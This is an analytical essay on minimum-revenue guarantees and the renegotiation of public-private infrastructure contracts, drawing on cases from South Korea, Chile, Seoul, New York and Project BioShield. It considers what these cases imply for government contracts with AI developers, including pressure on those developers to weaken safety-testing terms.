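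The paving data are slightly more relevant because Caltrans can deduct money for work that is late or fails to meet specifications. According to Bajari and colleagues' 2007 draft, these deductions averaged just under $10,000 per contract. But renegotiation would change the standard that a deduction enforces, so an agency could have fewer failures to penalise simply because it had lowered its requirements.

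There is no base rate for how often governments and suppliers weaken safety terms. Compiling one would require comparing successive versions of each contract, including the technical annexes, and deciding whether each change strengthened or weakened a safety term, but many of the relevant AI contracts are not public.

### How far AI resembles a toll road or a water system

AI contracts are much shorter than concessions, so there is less time to reopen them. The Global Infrastructure Hub's renegotiation figures, almost 20 per cent by year four and 45 per cent by year ten, both fit a risk of between 5 and 6 per cent a year. If a two-year AI contract carried the same risk, its chance of renegotiation would be about 11 per cent. But when a short contract expires, the parties can change any of its terms in the next one. A developer that wanted to drop an expensive test might wait a few months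 for renewal, and the change would not appear in a count of renegotiations.

Rapid change in AI could push the rate of renegotiation up, and this already seems to be happening in the software services industry. HFS Research's *AI drives IT contract renegotiations within 24 months as pricing models shift* reports that customers are asking to reopen contracts before they expire, to benefit sooner from savings made possible by AI. The pressure is greatest on contracts worth more than $50 million a year. The evidence comes from executives and analysts, without details of specific contracts, and it concerns price rather than safety terms.

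Competition among AI suppliers could lower the renegotiation rate, but only if agencies can switch models easily. Guasch attributes the low rates in telecommunications and energy partly to competition, since a government with other providers has less to fear if one threatens to leave. Telecommunications is a poor comparison because it had so few true concessions. Energy is a better one, but competition may not fully explain its low rate. Guasch notes that private power and pipeline projects commonly had long-term agreements to sell 80 to 90 per cent of their capacity, so the firms also faced less demand risk.

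A water company depends on its concession for most or all of its revenue, so it may need a rescue if its costs jump. A frontier AI developer also sells to businesses and consumers, so losing one government contract is less likely to ruin it, especially when the government has committed only about $2 million. The developer is therefore less likely to reopen the contract because it needs a rescue, but it also has less to lose by asking for new terms.

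Private sales can give a developer a reason to renegotiate a safety obligation. Suppose a government contract requires three months of testing before the developer releases a new model to anyone. If a rival is about to launch a competing product, the delay could cost the developer far more in private sales than the contract is worth. A toll-road operator has no similar reason to renegotiate, because its obligations do not delay sales to other customers.

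## How a minimum-revenue guarantee moves demand risk to the state

Toll-road operators and AI developers both must invest before they know how much their customers will pay. If demand is lower than expected, the firm loses money and may ask to change its contract. Under a minimum-revenue guarantee, the state bears part of that loss. The contract may also give the state a share of unusually high revenue.

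### From forecast to payment

A guarantee usually starts with a forecast of the firm's revenue in each year of the contract. The state guarantees a share of that forecast as a floor. At the end of each year, the two sides measure what the firm collected. If that is less than the floor, the state pays the difference.

*Public–Private Partnership Infrastructure Projects* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2011) reproduces a minimum-revenue guarantee from a 2002 South Korean contract. An appendix listed projected fare revenue for each operating year, and the government guaranteed 90 per cent of it. The government could also collect any revenue above a separate upper limit.

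If F is the floor and R is the firm's actual revenue, then

payment = max(0, F − R)

The payment is F − R when revenue is below the floor and zero otherwise.

This is also the payoff from a put option, a contract that gives its holder the right to sell something at a price fixed in advance. Someone who can sell a share for $90 gains $30 if its market price falls to $60, and can ignore the option if the price rises to $130. A firm with a revenue floor holds the same kind of right over a year's revenue. The state has in effect sold the firm that option, so it pays when revenue falls below the floor and gains nothing when revenue rises above it.

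Suppose forecast revenue for one year is $100 million and the guaranteed minimum is $90 million. Actual revenue could be $60 million, $100 million or $130 million. The table also includes a cap, under which the state takes all revenue above $110 million.

| Revenue ($ million) | Chance | State pays | State receives | Firm ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30% | 30 | 0 | 90 |
| 100 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
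| 130 | 30% | 0 | 20 | 110 |
| Average: 97 | | 9 | 6 | 100 |

The state has a 30 per cent chance of paying $30 million, so its expected payment is $9 million. The cap returns an expected $6 million to the state, which reduces its expected net cost to $3 million. The gap between the firm's best and worst years shrinks from $70 million to $20 million. If the floor and the cap were both $100 million, the firm would receive a fixed sum and the state would bear all the demand risk.

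A revenue floor costs the state more when demand is harder to predict, just as an option is worth more when prices are more volatile. If revenue in the example could be $40 million, $100 million or $150 million, with the same chances as before, average revenue would still be $97 million, but the state's expected payment would rise from $9 million to $15 million.

An optimistic forecast can cost the state even more. If the parties had forecast $120 million, a 90 per cent floor would be $108 million. The state would then pay $48 million when revenue was $60 million and $8 million when revenue was $100 million, for an expected cost of $17.6 million. Revenue would never reach a cap set at 110 per cent of the forecast, or $132 million. Overestimating demand by 20 per cent would raise the state's net cost from $3 million to $17.6 million.

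A firm without a guarantee bears the loss if its revenue forecast is too high. If the state guarantees a share of forecast revenue, a higher forecast raises the firm's guaranteed income, so the state needs a forecast from someone who does not benefit from a high one.

### Less reason to find customers

A guarantee can also weaken the firm's incentive to sell more. Suppose its revenue is heading for $60 million, and a $4 million sales campaign would raise that to $70 million. Without a guarantee, the campaign would earn the firm $6 million, ignoring the cost of serving the extra customers. With a guaranteed minimum of $90 million, the firm would receive the same amount whether or not it ran the campaign, so it would save the $4 million by not running it. The state would then pay $30 million to make up the shortfall, $10 million more than if the firm had run the campaign.

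Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care to avoid a loss when someone else will bear it. A cap causes a similar problem when demand is high, because the firm keeps none of the extra revenue.

The state can reduce the problem by covering only part of a shortfall. If it paid half the shortfall, the campaign would raise the firm's income by $5 million and be worth its cost. If it paid 80 per cent, the gain would be only $2 million and the firm would not run the campaign. The state therefore has to choose between protecting the firm more fully and giving it a stronger reason to sell.

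According to Kim and colleagues, the worst cases in South Korea were ports whose main user also held the guarantee. Such a company could collect guaranteed revenue without trying to attract more traffic. Kim and colleagues do not estimate how much traffic the ports lost this way.

### When a floor and a cap belong together

In *The Basic Public Finance of Public–Private Partnerships*, Engel, Fischer and Galetovic work out which contract a government should offer when demand is uncertain. In their model, a firm spends an amount I to build a project and recovers it through user fees, government subsidies or both. The fees the project could earn over its life have a present value of v, which nobody knows in advance. The firm dislikes risk, while the government cares only about the average result.

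The government could remove all the firm's risk by ensuring that the firm always recovers exactly I. If subsidies and tolls were equally efficient ways of paying the firm, it would not matter which the government used. When the firm keeps a dollar of tolls, the government cannot use that dollar to reduce taxes, so it costs taxpayers as much as a dollar of subsidy. Private finance therefore does not save public money by itself, even when users pay for everything.

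The model's main result comes from assuming that subsidies are more wasteful than tolls, because government agencies lose some of the money to overheads or corruption when they pay it out. The government should therefore let the firm rely on the available tolls before it pays any subsidy. If the tolls are certain to cover I eventually, the firm should keep them until it has recovered I and then hand over the road. If they can never cover I, the firm should keep all of them permanently and receive a subsidy for the shortfall. In both cases, the firm is fully insured against demand risk.

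A floor and a cap belong together when the tolls might or might not cover the cost. The floor, m, is then below I and the cap, M, is above it. If v is less than m, the firm keeps every toll and receives m − v in subsidy. If v is more than M, the concession ends once the firm has collected M. Between the two, the firm keeps every toll and receives no subsidy. The best floor and cap satisfy

u′(m − I) = (1 + z)u′(M − I)

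Here u′ is the value to the firm of one more dollar at a given level of profit, and z is the extra cost to society of paying a dollar in subsidy rather than in tolls. The contract must also be just good enough for the firm to accept.

In an early draft, Engel, Fischer and Galetovic (2006) began with a simple version of their model that has only two levels of demand, which makes a numerical example easier to follow. Suppose a road costs $100 million to build and its lifetime tolls will be worth either $60 million or $160 million, with equal chances. Full insurance would require a $40 million subsidy when demand is low. Suppose also that a dollar of subsidy costs society 20 per cent more than a dollar of tolls, and that the firm, whatever its wealth, would give up about $2 million to avoid an even bet on winning or losing $20 million. The model then gives a floor of about $91 million and a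 cap of about $110 million on the firm's revenue.

The firm then loses about $9 million if demand is low and gains slightly more if demand is high. The subsidy falls from $40 million to about $31 million. Exposing the firm to a little risk is worthwhile because it wants little compensation for a small risk, while cutting the subsidy saves money immediately. As the risk grows, the firm wants more compensation, which eventually cancels the saving. Here, sharing the risk lowers the expected cost by only a little under $0.5 million.

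The model assumes that the government can bear risk better than the firm. Some economists object that private investors can spread risk through capital markets at least as well. Engel, Fischer and Galetovic (2007), in a working-paper version, reply that the government should then privatise the project. They add that firms routinely demand guarantees because they consider the demand risk excessive. This is weak evidence that the government bears risk better, since a firm would welcome a free guarantee even if it could easily bear the risk itself.

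Real guarantees differ from the model's contract in three ways. Most concessions have a fixed length, so the government pays cash when demand is low instead of letting the firm collect tolls for longer. Many guarantees set a revenue floor for each year, so the state may have to pay after one bad year even if the road is very profitable over its lifetime. Revenue-sharing clauses usually divide any excess between the firm and the state, whereas in the model the state gets all of it. South Korea's upper limit was closer to the model here.

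Engel and colleagues find that if a firm can increase demand through its own effort, its income should keep rising with demand, even while it is receiving a subsidy. They consider this unimportant for roads, because inspectors can check service quality and the operator can do little else to attract drivers. A business that depends heavily on marketing and product design would need a guarantee that still rewarded extra sales.

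### Contracts that last until the firm has earned enough

A present-value-of-revenue contract for a toll road can relieve the firm of demand risk without any payment from the state. Each bidder names the total discounted revenue it wants, and the lowest bid wins. The concession lasts until the winner has collected that amount. If the winning bid is $100 million and the discount rate is 5 per cent, the firm needs about 14 years to collect it at $10 million a year and about 26 years at $7 million a year. The government must be confident that the tolls will eventually cover the cost of building the road, but it doesn't have to know that cost or predict traffic.

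If the road earned only $5 million a year, the tolls would just match the interest, and the firm would never reach $100 million. Slow recovery can cause trouble even if the firm eventually reaches that amount. Lu, Chao and Sheppard (2019) point out in *Government Guarantees for Mobilizing Private Investment in Infrastructure* that a longer concession may satisfy the firm's owners but be less attractive to its lenders, whose loans fall due on fixed dates.

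Britain agreed to a similar arrangement in 1987 for the £190 million Queen Elizabeth II Bridge, which the firm financed entirely with debt. The concession was to end after 20 years or when the tolls had repaid the debt with interest, whichever came first. The bridge opened in October 1991 and the concession ended in March 2002. Portugal's later concession for the Litoral Centro highway ends when the discounted tolls reach €784 million, but not before year 22 or after year 30, so the firm keeps some of the risk.

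In February 1999, Chile held the first open auction for such a contract, for Route 68 between Santiago and the coast. The winner bid $373 million, less than the public works ministry's $379 million estimate of construction and maintenance costs. Engel and colleagues suggest that the discount rate may have been too high. A high rate reduces the present value of future tolls, so the firm can collect more in tolls before it reaches its bid.

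According to Engel and colleagues, highway firms have opposed flexible-length contracts because they fear losing chances to renegotiate, and public works ministries tend to side with the firms. Finance ministries usually prefer these contracts because they reduce the demand for guarantees. Chile had given minimum-revenue guarantees on its earlier highway concessions. Its finance ministry was able to push for flexible-length contracts after the public works ministry overspent between 2000 and 2003, and Chile auctioned four more roads this way in 2007 and early 2008.

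### South Korea's bill

South Korea strengthened its revenue guarantees with a December 1998 law, after a financial crisis had caused private infrastructure investment to slump. For projects begun up to 2003, the state guaranteed 90 per cent of forecast revenue if it had initiated the project and 80 per cent if a private firm had proposed it. The guarantee could last up to 20 years. For projects begun in 2004 and 2005, the state shortened the period to 15 years and lowered the guaranteed share by ten percentage points every five years.

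Some contracts had their own terms. The next table uses figures from Kim and colleagues to show where eight national projects stood in 2007. A negative payment means the firm owed the state money.

| Project | Guaranteed share | Length of guarantee | Traffic as share of forecast | State payment (billion won) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incheon airport expressway | 80% | 20 years | 52% | 80.8 |
| Cheonan–Nonsan expressway | 82% | 20 years | 58% | 39.0 |
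| Daegu–Busan expressway | 90% | 20 years | 61% | 33.1 |
| Gwangju beltway, section 1 | 85% | 28 years | 43% | 11.7 |
| Woomyunsan tunnel | 85% | 30 years | 51% | 7.6 |
| New Mokpo port, 1-1 | 90% | 20 years | 65% | 2.9 |
| New Mokpo port, 1-2 | 80% | 20 years | 56% | 0.9 |
| Outer beltway, Ilsan–Toegyewon | 90% | 20 years | 185% | −16.7 |

Seven of the eight projects had less than two-thirds of the traffic the parties had forecast. The outer beltway had almost twice as much as expected, but it owed the state less than a tenth of what the state paid on the other seven. In principle, a government can use revenue from successful projects to cover its payments on the others, but this works poorly when most forecasts are too high.

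The annual bill rose from 65 billion won for two projects in 2001 to an estimated 376 billion won for eight projects in 2008. By then the state had paid about 1.39 trillion won (roughly $1.2 billion), nearly half of it to the Incheon airport expressway. The cost was likely to grow, because in 2007 the central government managed 37 contracts with guarantees and only eight of those projects were operating.

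The firms also earned high returns for investments with so much protection. According to Kim and colleagues, early investors received 5 to 8 percentage points more than the yield on five-year government bonds. The average real return on new road contracts fell from 9.1 per cent in 2000 to 5.1 per cent in 2008, even though the guarantees were becoming less generous. This suggests that early investors were paid too much for the risk they took, although lower interest rates may explain some of the fall. The researchers work for an institute that helps the government run the programme, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate its failings.

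The government ended guarantees for privately proposed projects in 2006 and for all other new projects in October 2009. It remained bound by the contracts it had already signed. Its replacement scheme based the floor on the cost of the investment, using the formula

A = Cr / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

where A is the annual floor, C is the private investment, r is the interest rate on government bonds and n is the number of operating years. An investment of 100 billion won over 30 years at 5 per cent would have a floor of about 6.5 billion won a year. If revenue later rose above the floor, the firm would have to return earlier subsidies.

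An inflated construction cost would raise this floor, but an inflated traffic forecast would not. The state also pays nothing unless the firm earns more than half the floor on its own. In the example, a firm with revenue of 3.2 billion won would receive nothing, while one with 3.3 billion won would receive 3.2 billion won from the state. This rule excludes the worst projects, but it gives a firm just below the threshold a strong reason to earn, or claim to have earned, slightly more.

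### Why the cost appears late

A guarantee creates a contingent liability, a payment the state will owe only if a stated event happens. A budget that records only cash spending will show no cost for the guarantee until revenue falls short, perhaps under a different government. A ten-year version of the $90 million floor described earlier would have an expected cost of $90 million, before discounting and without a cap, but a cash budget would show zero in the year of signing.

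South Korea long kept its public-private partnerships outside the normal accounting and regulation of government spending. The agency responsible for a project consulted the finance ministry about funding, then paid any claim from its own budget. Local governments had to pay for local projects themselves.

Accounting rules can encourage this. Under 2004 guidance from the EU's statistical office, a government could leave an asset off its balance sheet if the private partner bore the construction risk and either the demand risk or the risk of the service being unavailable. Engel and colleagues criticise this approach because the best contract often leaves the government with most of the demand risk. They would count partnerships in the budget the same way as public projects. They also argue in their working paper that a guarantee is a subsidy whose size depends on demand.

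Such promises can grow large, as they did in Portugal. The government paid some highway firms a "shadow toll" for each vehicle instead of charging drivers. Unlike payments under a revenue floor, shadow tolls rise with traffic, but both fall mainly on later budgets. In 2004, officials expected to owe €660 million a year by 2008, almost as much as the country's annual road budget.

A government could avoid the surprise by recording the expected cost of a guarantee when it signs. It would also need to publish the most it might have to pay in one year, because the expected cost is an average and doesn't show how much a bad year could cost. Lu and colleagues say that more transparent standards are developing, but that measuring these liabilities still requires complex estimates of the likelihood and size of payments.

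### Guaranteeing an AI developer's revenue

Road forecasters can count the cars on nearby roads, yet demand for South Korea's early projects was only about half the forecast. Forecasters of AI revenue have a much shorter history to work from, and a rival's new model can quickly make their estimates obsolete. Lu and colleagues describe a similar risk in older industries, where mobile phones displaced landlines and cheaper energy sources may leave power plants unused. A floor on AI revenue would therefore be an unusually valuable option for the developer and an expensive one for the state.

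Falling prices could trigger payments even when usage is growing. Suppose a developer expects to sell 100 million units of AI use at $1 each, and the state guarantees $90 million in revenue. If the price halves and customers buy 160 million units, revenue is $80 million and the state owes $10 million. But the developer may not need the money, because its costs per unit may have fallen too. The parties could instead guarantee the number of units sold or adjust the revenue guarantee for changes in price.

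Developers also have far more influence over demand than road operators do, since they decide what to charge, when to release a model and how many salespeople to employ. A guarantee could give them less reason to make useful but unpopular products easier to sell, and it might also affect their choices about safety testing. Revenue would also be harder to measure, because a toll road has one main source of income, whereas a developer can sell AI together with other software and decide how to divide the price between them. If the guarantee covered only one product, the developer could assign more of the price to the others and claim a larger shortfall.

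A single downturn could make several guarantees payable at once. Suppose the state gave four developers the $90 million floor from the first example, without a cap. Its expected payment would be $36 million a year, but it would owe $120 million if all four needed the full $30 million each in the same year. The chance of that would be less than 1 per cent if the developers' revenues were independent, but could be close to 30 per cent if all four depended on the same investment boom. The state's tax revenue might also be falling that year.

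Pakistan attracted 16 private power projects between 1997 and 2001 with a package that included protection against exchange-rate changes. According to Lu and colleagues, the projects increased the country's annual foreign-currency outflow by about $800 million, equivalent to 8 per cent of its exports. The World Bank concluded that Pakistan should have kept guarantees for its most important projects and checked whether it could afford them all together.

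Competition between developers could also make guarantees expensive, even if the market grows as expected. Suppose four firms each forecast $100 million in revenue, but one earns $190 million and the others earn $70 million each. Total revenue is still $400 million, but the state would owe the other three $20 million each. If revenue were also capped at $110 million, the state would receive $80 million from the top earner, more than the $60 million it owed. But a developer that hopes to dominate the market has good reason to refuse a cap.

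A present-value-of-revenue contract would help much less with AI than it does with roads. A highway can still earn tolls after 25 years, but customers may stop paying for an AI model within a few years of its release. Extending the contract would be worth little unless it covered the developer's later models, which would cost the developer more money to build.

The state also has less reason to take on demand risk where a private market already exists. Lu and colleagues think it entirely appropriate for private firms to bear this risk in established markets such as wireless networks. Revenue guarantees are rare even in transport. Lu and colleagues cite World Bank data that include about 45 guarantees among 2,267 projects between 1990 and 2018.

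If a government still wanted to offer an AI developer a revenue floor, it could cover half of any shortfall and cap its payment at $10 million a year. In the original example, this would reduce the state's expected cost from $9 million to $3 million. The developer would also still have a reason to sell in the worst years. Between $60 million and $70 million of revenue, the state's payment would stay at $10 million, so the developer would keep every extra dollar. But a developer with revenue of $60 million would still be $20 million below the floor after the state's payment, and might well ask for new terms.

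## Whether guaranteed revenue has reduced renegotiation

In Latin America, firms and governments reopened contracts with guaranteed revenue more often than similar contracts without it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if guarantees made contracts more stable. Guasch and colleagues studied 307 water and transport concessions, 63 of which had a minimum income guarantee. The counts below are calculated from percentages in their 2006 paper.

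| Who asked for the renegotiation | With a guarantee | Without a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Government alone | 21 (33%) | 73 (30%) |
| Firm, alone or jointly with the government | 26 (41%) | 42 (17%) |
| No renegotiation | 16 (25%) | 129 (53%) |
| All concessions | 63 | 244 |

The parties renegotiated 75 per cent of the guaranteed concessions and 47 per cent of the others. Most of the difference came from requests in which the firm took part.

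These counts don't show that guarantees cause renegotiation, because governments are more likely to offer them on risky projects. Suppose the parties would reopen 20 per cent of safe concessions and 60 per cent of risky ones, and a guarantee cuts the risky rate to 50 per cent. If all the risky projects and none of the safe ones get guarantees, the guaranteed contracts will still be renegotiated two and a half times as often as the rest, even though the guarantees reduced renegotiation. The mix of sectors matters too. Of the 53 requests that firms made on their own, 49 were in transport, where guarantees were also especially common.

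### Separating the guarantee from the risk

Guasch and colleagues try to remove this bias with a two-step method called instrumental variables. The first step uses outside circumstances to predict how likely each contract was to include a guarantee. The second tests whether contracts with a higher predicted chance were renegotiated more. The method works only if those circumstances affect renegotiation solely through the guarantee.

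In a 2002 working paper, Guasch and colleagues applied the method to renegotiations requested by firms. Before the correction, a guarantee had no statistically significant effect on the chance that a firm would reopen its contract. After the correction, a guarantee increased that chance. The effect was significant at the 1 per cent level, meaning that a result at least this strong would appear less than 1 per cent of the time if guarantees made no difference.

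But the first step predicted guarantees from the sector, the presence of a regulator, and ratings of corruption, bureaucratic quality and the rule of law. All of these could affect renegotiation directly, and the same paper finds that a regulator makes it rarer. According to a footnote, a suitable variable may not exist, in which case the estimate depends on the mathematical form of the model. Weak institutions might therefore explain part of the apparent effect of guarantees.

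The 2006 paper, which covers requests from governments, uses a more convincing method. For a Brazilian water contract signed in 1997, for example, it predicts whether there was a guarantee from how common guarantees were at that time in other countries' water contracts and in their transport contracts. Guarantees might become popular across a region for reasons unrelated to any one project's risk, such as advice from international lenders. The paper then estimates the chance that a government will reopen a given concession in a given year, allowing for the contract's age, the sector, economic growth, elections and several other factors.

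| Method | Effect of a guarantee on the yearly chance of government-led renegotiation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual guarantees, no correction | +3.7 percentage points | Yes, at 5% |
| Predicted guarantees | +4.9 percentage points | Yes, at 1% |
| Predicted guarantees, simpler linear model | +4.0 percentage points | No |

An effect of 4 or 5 points would be large, since governments reopened 94 concessions over 1,267 concession-years, or about 7 per cent a year. The researchers call the effect "consistently positive and strongly significant", but this doesn't fit the linear model they ran as a check on the other estimates. That model's margin of error runs from a reduction of about 2 points to an increase of about 10.

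The first step also estimated that a contract was less likely to include a guarantee when guarantees were more common in the same sector abroad, the opposite of what would be expected if they spread by fashion. This may be because the average for "other countries" leaves out the contract's own country, so it tends to be low for a country that used guarantees heavily and high for a country that rarely did. The prediction could then reflect lasting differences between countries, which it was meant to remove.

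The 94 cases also provide less evidence than 94 independent cases would. Mexico accounts for 57 of them and Brazil for 36, and nearly half occurred in either Mexico in 1995 or Brazil in 1999. Each country had a currency crisis around that time. If a government reopened a whole group of contracts for one reason, that group provides little more evidence than a single case.

Guasch and colleagues conclude that guarantees are inappropriate. They suggest that a guarantee may weaken a firm's incentive to control costs, encourage it to bid too low, or allow a project that should never have been built. When governments renegotiate, a simpler explanation is that the state wants to escape an expensive promise. Colombia owed its road concessionaires about $100 million in guarantee payments by 2004, and it adopted present-value-of-revenue auctions for new roads as a substitute for guarantees.

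The regressions do not support the idea that guarantees greatly reduce renegotiation, but they are too fragile to show that guarantees increase it. They also include guarantees only as a yes-or-no variable, so a floor at 60 per cent of forecast revenue counts the same as one at 90 per cent.

A more useful test would be whether guaranteed firms were less likely than others to reopen their contracts after a recession. Both papers find that slower growth leads to more renegotiation. In the 2006 paper, each percentage point of lost growth raised the chance of a government-led renegotiation the following year by about half a percentage point. But neither paper reports whether a guarantee reduced that effect.

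### Chile's flexible-length contracts

Chile's present-value-of-revenue contracts protect firms from weak demand in a different way, by lasting longer when traffic is low. Engel, Fischer and Galetovic (2020), in *Public–Private Partnerships*, compared 15 of these contracts with 20 fixed-length ones, measuring the average value of renegotiated changes as a share of the initial investment.

| Period | Fixed length (20 contracts) | Present value of revenue (15 contracts) |
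|---|---|---|
| Construction | 32.0% | 3.6% |
| First eight years of operation | 25.2% | 2.5% |
| Total | 57.2% | 6.1% |

On a highway that cost $100 million, renegotiation would add about $57 million under a fixed-length contract and $6 million under a present-value-of-revenue contract. The difference is probably too large for a few unusual projects to explain all of it. But these figures measure only the value of the changes, not how often the parties renegotiated or which side asked to.

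The table also does not compare firms that had protection with firms that had none. *Financing PPP Projects with PVR Contracts* (Engel, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Chile offered minimum traffic guarantees from the start of its concession programme, so many of the heavily changed fixed-length contracts already had some protection against weak demand. If demand protection explains the gap, its form must matter a great deal. An annual floor covers part of a shortfall, whereas a flexible-length contract lets the firm collect tolls until it has all the revenue it bid for, as long as the road can eventually earn that much.

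More than half of the gap between the two kinds of contract arose during construction, when weak traffic is a less likely reason to renegotiate. The gap was 28 percentage points during construction and 23 points in the first eight years of operation. Lenders or owners may worry about future traffic while a road is being built, and some projects improve roads that already collect tolls. Still, such a large gap before opening suggests that something besides demand risk contributed to it.

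A 2010 change in Chilean law is one possible explanation for the fall in renegotiation. The law required competitive tenders for any work added to a concession, barred the existing firm from bidding for it, and created an independent panel of experts to review renegotiations. Average renegotiation during highway construction then fell from 26.1 per cent of the initial investment, across 29 contracts, to 0.7 per cent, across 15. Flexible-length contracts had become the norm only from about 2007, so many of them came under the new rules, and the effects of the two reforms are hard to separate.

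Timing could distort the comparison in other ways. The older, fixed-length contracts went through the recession that began in 1998, and five of them were changed to flexible length after their revenue collapsed. A highway awarded after 2010 could not have operated for eight years by 2020, so some of the newer contracts may have had less time to accumulate changes. Chile's officials also had more experience by then.

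The government may have chosen present-value-of-revenue contracts for roads that were already easier to manage. When it auctioned Route 68, the first highway to use one, it wanted the option of building a competing road later. This type of contract made that easy because it sets a fair price for ending the concession early, roughly the winning bid minus the revenue the firm has already collected. Bidders on Route 68 could also buy a minimum income guarantee. Two did, but the winner did not.

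The buyout price may itself prevent disputes, whatever happens to demand. In *When and How to Use Public-Private Partnerships in Infrastructure*, Engel, Fischer and Galetovic describe a California toll road that lacked one. The express lanes on State Route 91 attracted so many drivers that they nearly filled at peak times, and the free lanes beside them needed widening. The contract forbade the state to add capacity without the firm's consent. A buyout failed, with a disputed price of $274 million for lanes that had cost $130 million to build, and a local transport authority had to negotiate the purchase. Demand was strong, so a revenue floor would not have helped.

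Engel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the new contracts caused the fall in renegotiation. They have also promoted this kind of contract since the 1990s. The Chilean figures are consistent with the claim that fuller protection against weak demand reduces renegotiation, but the 2010 reform alone could explain much of the difference.

### Seoul Metro Line 9

A firm with a revenue guarantee may still want more revenue, and the government that gave the guarantee may regret it. Both happened on Line 9 of the Seoul metro, which a private consortium opened in July 2009. The city had guaranteed the operator's revenue for 15 years, at 90 per cent of the forecast for the first five years, 80 per cent for the next five and 70 per cent for the last five.

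In April 2012 the operator announced it would raise the basic fare from 1,050 to 1,550 won. The city refused to allow this, and the operator sued and lost in 2013. The guarantee had not settled who controlled fares, which affected both the operator's income and how much the city would have to pay.

The two sides reached a much broader settlement in October 2013. The original investors, including a fund run by the Australian bank Macquarie, sold their shares to a group made up mostly of insurers. The city took control of fares and replaced the revenue guarantee with a promise to make up the difference when fares fell short of a standard cost that included a return for investors. The promised return dropped from about 8.9 to about 4.9 per cent, and the city expected to save roughly 3.2 trillion won over the remaining life of the concession.

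The city renegotiated the guarantee itself. Political pressure over fares and subsidies gave it a reason to reopen the contract, and lower interest rates helped it find investors who would accept less. A state that owes regular payments under a guarantee can gain directly by renegotiating them away. The same motive might explain some of the government-led renegotiations in Latin America, although the regressions can't confirm it.

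The new arrangement still protected investors from weak demand, arguably better than the old guarantee, which was due to shrink. Line 9 is poor evidence that the state abandons firms once a guarantee becomes expensive, because the city replaced one kind of protection with another that cost it less.

### New York's offshore wind farms

New York guaranteed its offshore wind developers a price, which is a narrower guarantee than a revenue floor. Between 2019 and 2022 the state's energy agency signed contracts with four projects to pay them a set amount for each megawatt-hour of electricity. If the market price was lower, the state's programme would make up the difference. The developers would earn nothing until they built the wind farms, and the contracts did not adjust the set price for inflation.

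Construction costs and interest rates then rose sharply. In June 2023 the developers asked the state's utility regulator, the New York Public Service Commission, to raise their prices.

| Project | Original price per megawatt-hour | Requested price | Price after rebidding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empire Wind 1 | $118 | $160 | $155 |
| Empire Wind 2 | $108 | $178 | No new contract in that round |
| Beacon Wind | $118 | $191 | No new contract in that round |
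| Sunrise Wind | $110 | $140 | $146 |

The increases ranged from 27 per cent for Sunrise Wind to about 65 per cent for Empire Wind 2. The state had already promised to support the price of whatever the projects produced, so demand was not the problem. The guaranteed price made rising costs more dangerous for the developers, who could not pass them on to customers.

The commission rejected the requests on 12 October 2023 to protect electricity customers and the integrity of competitive bidding. But the refusal didn't keep the developers to their original terms. The state quickly organised a new competition and allowed developers to enter existing projects. The developers of Empire Wind 2 and Beacon Wind gave up their contracts in early 2024. The developers of Empire Wind 1 and Sunrise Wind won new contracts, which they signed that June.

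Sunrise Wind got a higher price than the one the commission had refused. The developers had to compete for the new contracts, and the prices are not perfectly comparable because other terms also differed. Even so, two of the four projects got most or all of the increase they had requested. Counting only amended contracts would show no successful renegotiation.

The developers could take this risk partly because they could afford to walk away. They had spent money on development but had not yet built most of the equipment, and costs had risen so much that the old contracts were worth little or nothing to them. Guaranteed revenue discourages a firm from endangering its contract only if the contract is still worth keeping.

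### VaxGen and Project BioShield

The American biotechnology company VaxGen had a buyer for its entire order and still could not meet its obligations. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US government wanted vaccines that had almost no commercial market. Congress created Project BioShield in July 2004 and set aside about $5.6 billion over ten years so the government could promise to buy such products before companies finished developing them.

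That November, the Department of Health and Human Services agreed to buy 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine from VaxGen for $877.5 million. The department had committed to the purchase, but it would pay only when VaxGen delivered usable vaccine. VaxGen therefore faced very little demand risk but a great deal of technical risk, and it had to find money to keep working until delivery.

The contract originally required the first 25 million doses within two years. VaxGen fell behind, and during 2006 the department gave it more time. In November the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped VaxGen from starting its next clinical trial because of doubts about whether the vaccine would remain stable in storage. The department gave VaxGen until 18 December to begin the trial. VaxGen missed the deadline, and the department cancelled the contract the next day.

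The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the failure in 2007. It found that the department had awarded the contract too early in the vaccine's development, that VaxGen had taken unrealistic risks in accepting the terms, and that neither side had known some important testing requirements at the outset. The guaranteed purchase couldn't make up for any of these problems, and it may have made the first two worse by encouraging both sides to sign before they knew whether the vaccine would work.

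The department was willing to move delivery dates, but it did not waive the evidence that the FDA wanted. Although the FDA is part of the same department, its reviewers, not the officials managing the contract, decided whether the trial could start. This division of responsibility probably protected the safety requirement more than the promise of money did, because VaxGen stood to earn hundreds of millions of dollars by delivering sooner.

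Congress responded to the wider problem with a law signed on the day of the cancellation. The law allowed the government to pay up to half the value of a BioShield contract before delivery, as the company reached agreed milestones. These payments help a company that would otherwise run out of cash during development. They also mean the government loses more if it cancels, which could make it more willing to extend a deadline.

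### Weak demand and other reasons to ask

In principle, a revenue floor removes one reason for a firm to renegotiate its contract. If a firm has annual costs of $80 million and its revenue falls to $60 million, it loses $20 million and will want better terms. With a floor of $90 million, it makes a profit of $10 million and has much less reason to ask. But the floor protects the firm only from weak demand, not from rising costs. If its costs rise to $110 million, it loses $20 million even with the floor.

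Demand protection should help in cases like the Dulles Greenway, a toll road in Virginia. According to Engel and colleagues, it opened in 1995 with about a quarter of the expected traffic and defaulted the next year. Its lenders restructured the debt, and in 2001 the road's owners obtained another 20 years to collect tolls. A contract that extended automatically could have avoided that negotiation, but the road might still have needed help if its income had been too low to cover its debt payments in the meantime.

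Direct evidence that an actual guarantee prevented such a request is much harder to find, because a firm that doesn't ask for new terms leaves no record of the request it would otherwise have made. The ideal data would include the reason for each request and comparable contracts with and without a guarantee. The Latin American regressions don't include the reasons, and every group in the Chilean comparison had some protection. Engel and colleagues also note that governments routinely renegotiate transport contracts when the existing guarantees prove insufficient.

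The evidence that guarantees leave other causes of renegotiation in place is stronger, because one clear case is enough to show that a cause can persist under a guarantee. New York's developers asked for more money because of costs, and VaxGen needed more time because of technical trouble. Seoul reopened its guarantee over fares and public spending. These cases don't show how common such requests are, and only Seoul's contract had a true revenue floor. But costs and technical trouble would probably matter just as much under a floor, since neither depends on how many customers the firm has.

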